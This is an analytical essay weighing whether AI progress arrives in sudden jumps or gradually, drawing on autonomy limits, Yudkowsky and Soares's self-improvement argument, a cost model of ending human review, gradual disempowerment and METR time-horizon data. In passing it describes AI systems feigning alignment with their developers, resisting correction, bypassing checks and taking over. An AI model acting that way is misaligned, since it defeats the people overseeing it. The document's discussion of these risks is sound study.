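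They put the line there because a safeguard stops working at that point, even if the total risk doesn't jump. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. An agent that could rewrite or bypass such checks would remove this last protection.

Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit to full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that an agent becomes more useful as an assistant with every level of autonomy. They acknowledge that supporters of full autonomy hope it will help with problems such as hunger and climate change, but answer that people should keep some control even over a system with such abilities.

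The more serious objection is that the line does not match the danger very closely. The paper warns that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, but the agent would need only a payment tool to do so. An agent that writes and tests a sorting program on an isolated computer would reach the top level in the table, though it could hardly hurt anybody. The paper's introduction defines a fully autonomous system more narrowly, as one that runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt the isolated agent. But the exemption would then depend on how well the isolation works, which is again a matter of degree.

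Mitchell and colleagues can still defend a fixed line. The risk of a car crash rises with each drink, but the law sets one alcohol limit because the police need a rule they can enforce. A ban on agents that run their own unrestricted code could be sensible for the same reason. Such a ban would create a discontinuity in the rules, but it would not be evidence that one already existed in the machines.

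### When ability outgrows its record

Yudkowsky's argument concerns competence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes. Human intelligence is general, since the same abilities that helped our ancestors survive on the savannah eventually took people to the moon.

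General ability can also help with AI research, so a sufficiently good system could speed up its own improvement. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each added layer of uranium and graphite slightly raised the number of new fissions that each fission caused. Once this number passed one, the reaction could grow on its own.

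The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to its own design lets it find k further improvements of the same size. The total from one initial improvement is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), as long as k is below 1.

If k is 0.5, the total is 2 improvements. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until a resource such as computing power runs out. A small, steady rise in k can therefore have very little effect for a long time and then a very large one.

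Yudkowsky's other premise, from his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", is that tests on weaker systems may not reveal the most important problems, because many dangers do not naturally appear until a system is strong enough to be dangerous. For instance, a system must be quite capable before it can usefully pretend to share its developers' aims. He also expects that rapid gains in ability will undermine several safety measures at once.

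Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there is a critical gap between "before", when an AI cannot kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it could do both. Researchers can learn from their mistakes before the gap, but after it, the methods that developers tried on weaker systems would have to work the first time. A good safety record before the gap would therefore be a poor guide to what comes next.

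The chain reaction is a weaker argument for suddenness than it first appears. If k is 1.01 and each round of improvement takes a year, the yearly gain takes about seventy years to double. A fast break requires k to be well above one or the rounds to be short, and whether either holds is an empirical question. Hanson doubted that a single system would pull far ahead, arguing that progress comes mostly from many small improvements that many firms develop and share. Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version of a system usually comes first also counts against a sudden break.

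Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the 2025 book's claim that humanity gets only one try depends on a sudden leap in ability, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to show that such a leap will happen. If abilities grow gradually, researchers can study systems nearly as strong as the dangerous ones and improve their methods along the way.

Max Harms, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the book's argument does not depend on a rapid takeoff. People can cross a point of no return slowly, and even then there would be a first system that could win a conflict with humanity, with no earlier example to learn from. This is a fair distinction, but slow progress would give researchers more time to find out whether their methods keep working as systems grow stronger. The main question is whether a system that would lose such a conflict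 behaves enough like one that would win it for the earlier tests to be informative.

### Mechanism, status and measured results

Osmond and Jego argue for a break in mechanism, because the loop changes how software produces its effects. Matthias argues for a break in moral and legal status, because there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible for the harm. Mitchell and colleagues combine the two. They identify a mechanism, code that an agent writes for itself, and draw a conclusion about what developers may build. Only Yudkowsky argues for a break in measured results, in which abilities or harms would depart sharply from their earlier trends.

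The mechanism and the status can both change while every measured curve stays smooth. Suppose an airline handles 100,000 booking changes a year, making 1,000 mistakes in the first year and 100 fewer each year after that. A fixed script handles the changes for the first five years, and then the airline replaces it with a slightly better software agent. Mistakes fall from 600 in the fifth year to 500 in the sixth, continuing the trend.

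A graph of the mistakes would not show that an agent had replaced the script. But in the fifth year an engineer could trace each mistake to a line of the script and find out who wrote it, while in the sixth, for many of the 500 mistakes, nobody can explain why the agent chose the steps it did. If Matthias is right, some customers now have nobody to blame, although fewer customers have reason to complain.

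A change in status can also be gradual. Matthias describes the programmer's loss of control as "not sudden but gradual", from software that people wrote line by line to programs that evolve in a simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his view as saying that people bear less responsibility as they have less control. But a court must find an engineer either negligent or not, so a gradual loss of control can still change the verdict abruptly.

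A measured curve could also break without a new mechanism, for example if developers trained a larger model by the same method and it turned out to be far better at AI research. Smooth curves are therefore no evidence against Osmond and Jego or Matthias. They count against Yudkowsky only if progress before his critical point is a good guide to progress after it, which he denies.

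## The case that gradual causes bring sudden changes

A middle position between these two views starts from the loan example, in which the error rate fell steadily until it passed a threshold, and the bank then ended its review at once. Some of the clearest real examples of this pattern come from the history of Atlantic crossings.

### Aircraft and missiles

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest passenger liners. AI Impacts calculates that this put the record for crossing the Atlantic 351 years ahead of its trend. Aircraft speeds, however, had risen gradually. In AI Impacts' data on airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, the only jump of more than ten years came in 1956, when the record moved 19 years ahead of its trend.

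The difference is due to range. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which record-breaking liners did not average until around 1909. Grace points out that if the aircraft could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But early aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, and then the record reflected all that progress at once.

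In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Until then, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by aircraft, at 288 knots. The R-7 could cross at roughly 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate.

A ballistic missile has power only at the start of its flight and then coasts like a thrown stone, so it has to be fast to go far. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees to cover a distance R must have a horizontal speed of

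√(gR / 2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

For 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives. A missile on this path could not have been only slightly faster than the aircraft, because at that speed it would have fallen into the sea.

Someone who followed rocket speeds before 1957 could therefore have forecast the jump. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and the formula gives the speed they needed to cross an ocean. The transatlantic record alone wasn't enough to forecast it, because rockets didn't appear in the record until they could make the crossing. To forecast such a jump, one has to find the quantity that is holding the technology back and track it.

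The date of a sudden change is harder to forecast than its size. Anyone could have looked up airspeeds in 1914 and seen that a successful Atlantic flight would easily beat the liners. But the flight also depended on a cash prize from the *Daily Mail*, which was on hold during the First World War. The limiting quantity is also easier to identify in hindsight, and Grace leaves open whether many discontinuities arise in this way.

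The 1919 record was a jump in capability, but travellers did not abandon ships that year. According to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, transatlantic air services began only in the mid-1930s, and the pressurised aircraft of 1945 made regular services possible. AirlineRatings' *How The Jet Airliner Eclipsed Ocean Liners* says that jets affected passenger shipping almost immediately when they arrived in the late 1950s. Use had its own threshold, presumably involving price and comfort, and passed it about forty years after the record.

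### When review stops paying

The bank in the loan example chose the error rate at which it would stop reviewing, but such a threshold can also be calculated from costs. Suppose a machine makes one kind of decision and a person can review each instance. Let p be the probability that the machine is wrong, L the cost of an error that takes effect, c the cost of one review, and r the share of errors that the reviewer misses.

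Without review, the expected cost per decision is pL. With review it is c + rpL, because the organisation pays for every check and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is worth its cost as long as c + rpL is less than pL, which means that

p > c / (L(1 − r)).

Once p falls below this value, review costs more than it saves. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. The two rules are the same if the errors left after review are a fixed share, r, of the machine's errors.

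Suppose a review costs $2, an error costs $1,000, and the reviewer misses one error in five. The threshold is then 2 / (1,000 × 0.8), or 0.25 per cent. A machine that starts with an error rate of 8 per cent and halves it every year reaches the threshold after five years (4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25). An organisation that follows the rule reviews every decision until then and none afterwards, even though the error rate falls by fewer percentage points in the fifth year than in any earlier year.

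The organisation's costs do not jump at the threshold either. A reviewed decision costs $2 for the check and $0.50 for missed errors, while an unreviewed one costs $2.50 for errors alone. But the number of errors that take effect rises from 50 to 250 per 100,000 decisions. Managers who watch only total costs would not notice that five times as many customers were suffering an error. Ending review multiplies the number of errors by 1/r, where r is the share of errors that reviewers miss, so the jump is largest where the reviewers were best.

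The date depends little on the assumed value of r. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments, assumes that people successfully correct 80 per cent of the real errors that an AI flags, and also tries 60 and 100 per cent. In the example here, using 60 or 100 per cent would put the threshold at 0.33 or 0.2 per cent respectively, and the two dates would be only about nine months apart. The cost of an error matters much more because it varies so widely between tasks.

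### From single tasks to a whole economy

Here is the same calculation for three tasks that differ only in what an error costs.

| Cost of an error | Error rate at which review stops paying | Years until the machine reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2.5% | about 1.7 |
| $1,000 | 0.25% | 5 |
| $10,000 | 0.025% | about 8.3 |

If an error costs ten times as much, the machine replaces the person only about 3.3 years later, because its error rate halves every year.

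Suppose an economy has 1,000 such tasks, with error costs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $10,000. About 150 tasks a year lose their reviewers between 1.7 and 8.3 years after the start. The total without review rises in an almost straight line, as it did for the 1,000 banks that dropped review at different times.

The line is straight only if the tasks reach their thresholds at different times, but several things can make many tasks reach them at once. Many companies may buy the same model from one supplier. If a new version cuts the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent overnight, instead of over two years, about 300 tasks lose their reviewers at once. Prices can have the same effect. If the cost of a review doubles, every threshold doubles, and about 150 tasks lose their reviewers even though the machines have not improved.

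A change in the law could have an even larger effect. Suppose the law requires a human signature on all 1,000 tasks, and parliament repeals this rule after six years. By then about 650 tasks have passed their thresholds, creating a large deployment overhang, and review of all 650 can end at once.

The change could also reverse. If a series of lawsuits made every error ten times as costly, companies following the rule would bring back review for up to 500 tasks. Restoring review would probably take longer than dropping it, since companies that had dismissed their reviewers would need to find and train new ones.

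### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is partial review. The rule produces a jump because it treats all decisions of one kind as equally likely to be wrong. If a system can identify its doubtful decisions, an organisation can apply the rule to each decision separately and stop reviewing the safest ones first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. Review could fall gradually from these levels as the systems improved.

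*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer would follow a rule of this kind. The reviewer checked drafts of a short financial brief, and nine look-ups covered every line. Its instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if the chance that the draft contained an error was above 4.5 per cent. The reviewer checked more when the experimenters gave it a higher error rate, but it did not follow the rule exactly. Partial checks also had some value in this task, whereas all-or-nothing review is best only if they have none. This is a serious objection to the idea of a sudden jump, though the experiment covered one AI model and no people. But a review team has fixed costs, so an organisation might reduce review gradually for years and then close the team in one step.

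The calculation also treats c and r as constants, but both may rise as machines improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. The threshold then rises as the error rate falls. If the reviewer misses three errors in five and each review costs $3, the threshold for the $1,000 task is 0.75 per cent, and the machine reaches it after about 3.4 years instead of five.

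Reviewers' time is also scarce, so an hour spent on one decision delays others. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay as a drawback of review. Its model can have more than one stable-looking solution for the same workload. Some of these are congested, and in them an error must be more likely than in less congested ones before review is worthwhile. The paper does not work out how an organisation would move between solutions, but such a move could be another source of sudden change.

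An average value of r can make review look more protective than it is if the errors people miss are the most harmful ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with a software agent that operates a computer. People who read the usual log of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

Liability matters because L has to be the cost of an error to whoever decides whether to keep review. If an error costs a customer $1,000 but the company pays only $100 of that, the company will stop review after 1.7 years, over three years sooner than if it paid the full cost. A law that made the company pay the full amount would remove this difference.

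A company can also misjudge how many errors the machine makes. Under the rule, review is worthwhile as long as the errors that reviewers catch would have cost more than the reviews, so the company doesn't need to know how many they miss. But the missed errors affect how many errors it should expect after review ends. Suppose reviewers catch 200 errors in 100,000 decisions, the break-even point in the $1,000 example. If the company believes they miss one in five, it will expect 250 errors to take effect after review ends. If they really miss three in five, there will be 500. Ending review was the right decision by the company's own accounting, but the errors harm twice as many people as it expected.

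Habit can keep a review going long after it stops being worthwhile, or make it ineffective long before then. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who skims a code change as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. In the studies it discusses, people checked more carefully when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. These findings fit the direction of the model, but they also mean that actual review can decline gradually while the official procedure stays the same. In that case, very little may change when the company stops requiring a signature.

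### Losing influence by small steps

In a more pessimistic version of the gradual view, the damage might never appear as a jump. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI, even if no AI system seized power or conspired with others.

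The argument begins with why these institutions serve people reasonably well today. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but the institutions also need people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives it a reason to educate its citizens and avoid antagonising too many of them. Companies need workers, whose wages allow them to be customers too. In the United States, pay for labour makes up around 60 per cent of economic output, and consumer spending around 70 per cent.

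If machines do this work, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if everyone keeps the right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. They expect competition to drive the process, because a company that insists on close human oversight will fall behind one that doesn't. In the earlier calculation, competition raises c, since the cost of a review now includes the customers lost to a faster rival.

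The obvious remedies may shift the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. These people can still buy food, but they now depend on the state for income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use such examples to argue that the economy, culture and the state could weaken human influence together, instead of keeping one another in check.

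*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may grow richer while machines make a growing share of the decisions, and the prosperity hides people's loss of influence. In the absolute form, people can no longer secure basic needs because AI-driven businesses outbid them for land and energy. This gradual account still allows for abrupt change, since an illustrative graph in the paper shows wages rising at first and then collapsing before automation is complete.

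*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models, suggests that people will probably compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous agents. If such teams win because they are efficient, but their work poorly reflects the values of their human members, human influence could decline while people still nominally do the job.

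Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, objects that people would still own the companies and the machines, so the income that used to go to workers would go to human owners. AI systems could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax any income the systems earned for themselves. Davidson accepts that this would concentrate wealth and power among a few people, but he doubts that the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would let themselves lose control too, particularly if truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that a future in which everybody loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

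This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but it gives little reason to think that people who own no shares would keep theirs. Ownership and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would have less and less reason to serve its citizens.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because a well-aligned AI might make better ones. Kulveit and colleagues must also assume that institutions would drift away from what people want, and he finds their examples too abstract to show that the pressure would be strong enough to cause this.

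His other main objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond. This is true only if people notice the problem while they can still act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence and the permanent loss of any realistic way to restore it. The second condition could create a threshold in an otherwise gradual decline. A company that automates its last review team can go back to hiring reviewers while some people still know the work, but perhaps not a generation later, and the change may not happen on any single day.

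Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the decline would stay gradual. He objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but hardly any that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements or open conflict. He expects countries to follow different paths, some of which could reverse or change abruptly. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but suggest that AI-assisted surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective.

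Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect advanced AI, possibly before it arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing work to machines could likewise cause upheaval while the machines are still improving at their usual pace. However, his historical examples suggest that such resistance may not last. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived.

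## Whether AI capability advances in a steady direction

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Kulveit disagree about what better AI will do to the world, but all three expect AI to keep getting better. There is good reason to expect this, because abilities seldom disappear and companies keep adding computing power and research. Developers keep the methods that work and can return to an older model if a new one disappoints. But these reasons don't show that AI will improve at a steady rate, which anyone who extends a graph to 2028 must also assume.

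Ordinary test scores are a poor measure of how fast AI capability is advancing, because they rank models without showing how far apart they are. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent may take a small improvement or a very large one, depending on how hard the newly solved questions are. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tries to avoid this problem by measuring capability by how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete.

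### From timed people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses estimates.
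2. METR puts the model in a loop with tools and runs it six times on each task. Most scoring is automatic, but people check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is logistic, which means that it has a flattened S-shape. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success is

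p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the result is one half whatever b is. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and b = 1, the curve gives 80 per cent on 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent on four-hour tasks. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 15 minutes to an hour counts as the same step as going from one hour to four.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that a model can replace an employee for two hours, since METR's tasks have clear success criteria and need no knowledge of an existing project. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph to suggest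 that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but METR rejects the idea that even an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs.

### The series and its doubling times

The values down to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the value and interval for Opus 4.6.

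| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
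| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | outside the reliable range |

The direction is clear, but the rate depends on the starting year and on the tasks. METR calculated these doubling times:

| Models released since | Old set of 170 tasks | New set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old values for the earliest models) |
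| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

These differences greatly affect forecasts. If a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes doubles every 196 days, it reaches about 70 hours after two years, or less than two working weeks. If it doubles every 89 days, it reaches nearly 1,600 hours, or about nine working months.

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring AI capability by how long tasks take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through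 the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their progress in those years looks faster when measured in minutes than when measured by task difficulty.

The easy stretch cannot explain the later growth, however. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. That is much faster than the long-run doubling time of 196 days, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

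Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such errors in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. However, an error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic graph moves up or down, but its slope stays the same.

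ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their times for those tasks are too short, and the horizons of the newest models are too low compared with those of older ones. Progress would then be faster than METR's graph suggests.

METR also revised its estimates in March 2026, after correcting a mistake in regularisation, a setting that constrains the shape of the fitted curve. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. If the estimate for Opus 4.5 fell by the full 20 per cent and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not change, the doubling time between them would be about 130 days instead of 113.

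A harder problem is that by early 2026 METR had few tasks left that the best models failed, and it needs such tasks to locate the 50 per cent point. Only 31 of the 228 tasks had an estimated length of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of these. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The series therefore cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down after Opus 4.6.

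In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

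One likely reason is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that score well. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research question, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Steady progress on METR's original tasks is therefore weaker evidence about jobs that consist largely of such choices.

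### Two other measures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that did not take all the same tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, puts GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 166.

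Epoch found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The rate has been fairly steady since then, and the 16-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra also works out to about 15 points a year.

These figures fit METR's reasonably well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon, so at 15 points a year the horizon doubles every four months. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models in METR's own sample.

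The overall index score also doesn't show how a model's performance varies between skills. In Jaeho Lee's breakdown, Astra sets a record of 170 in mathematics but scores 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A company that needs a model to maintain its software can therefore choose the wrong one if it goes by the overall score.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks far more abrupt. In this set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, players get no instructions and must work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent at launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in early September. The foundation treats these scores as comparable because it ran the models with the same standard harness, the program that connects a model to the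 puzzles.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The model was the same, so the difference of 37 percentage points came from the software around it. A company that upgrades only this software could see a large change in what its agent can do.

AI Impacts' measure cannot show whether the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent is a discontinuity, because it requires an earlier rate of progress and the test had no earlier results. The record starts near zero because the designers wanted puzzles that the models of the day could not solve. Once models begin to succeed on such a test, their scores can rise steeply even if their underlying abilities improve at the usual pace.

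### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Researchers have disagreed about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects many examples, including arithmetic, in which models scored close to chance up to a certain size and much better above it. If abilities really do appear this way, it would be hard to predict from tests of small models what a larger one could do.

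Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is q¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
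|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an arithmetic test gives no partial credit, a model can improve steadily on single digits while its test score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family with a rule that gave partial credit, and the jumps became smooth improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

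A model's score can jump even when the model itself improves gradually, if the test gives credit only for fully correct answers. This all-or-nothing standard is often the one that matters in practice. If a bank's agent gets nine digits of a ten-digit account number right, the payment still goes wrong. Customers would therefore see a sudden improvement when the agent began getting whole numbers right, although an engineer who counted correct digits could have predicted it.

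The scoring rule explains many of the early examples of sudden jumps, but probably not all of them. In later work, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even with scoring that gave partial credit.

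### Why half the time is not enough

Long tasks resemble the ten-digit number, because one mistake can spoil the whole result. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing per minute of a task's human length. Its chance of success would then halve with each additional length h:

p(t) = 2^(−t / h).

If a model's failure rate is constant over the length of a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time (its 80 per cent horizon) should be log₂(1 / 0.8), or about 0.32, times its 50 per cent horizon. On METR's old set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. The gap is smaller for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's horizons for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80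 per cent, whereas a constant failure rate predicts 44 minutes at 80 per cent.

The likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some short tasks must also contain something a model cannot do, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon.

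Running an agent again fixes fewer mistakes when some tasks always fail. If every task were a coin toss, two attempts would give at least one success 75 per cent of the time, and ten attempts would do so 99.9 per cent of the time. If instead a third of the tasks always succeeded, a third always failed and the rest were coin tosses, two attempts would give a success on 58 per cent of tasks, and no number of attempts could raise this above 67 per cent. A person or a reliable automatic check must also identify which attempt worked.

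Unsupervised use usually requires a success rate far above 80 per cent. In the earlier calculation, where an error cost $1,000 and a review $2, reviewing a decision stopped being worth the cost once the error rate fell to 0.25 per cent. Assuming a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would meet that standard only on tasks that take a person up to about one minute. Extending a logistic curve through its 50 and 80 per cent time horizons instead gives a limit of less than one second.

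Neither figure is a measurement. METR does not report even a 99 per cent horizon, because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time. But the two curves agree at 50 per cent and differ by a factor of about a hundred at the level that matters here. A company therefore can't use a 50 per cent horizon to decide when to stop reviewing an agent's work, and needs a record of errors on its own tasks.

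METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are alike. If so, the one-minute horizon estimated for Opus 4.5 by assuming a constant failure rate would grow to an hour in later models after about six doublings, or two years at four months each. That would be rapid progress, but it also means that a model with a 50 per cent horizon of nearly five hours can still be far from doing an hour's work unsupervised.

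The gap is even wider on real work. Naam estimates from company data that models reach 80 per cent success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The horizons he projects from the Epoch index and METR's graph are 33 and 41 times longer. He also argues that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

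His figures are useful evidence that a model with a horizon of several hours cannot necessarily do several hours of any given job, but they are weaker evidence about the rate of improvement. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, success rates would understate the models' progress.

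### AI that speeds up AI research

Steady progress could accelerate if AI systems did more of the research that improves them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI adds that people remain central to the research.

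The most direct outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result of the 11-week investigation, which is that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's version of the Epoch index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

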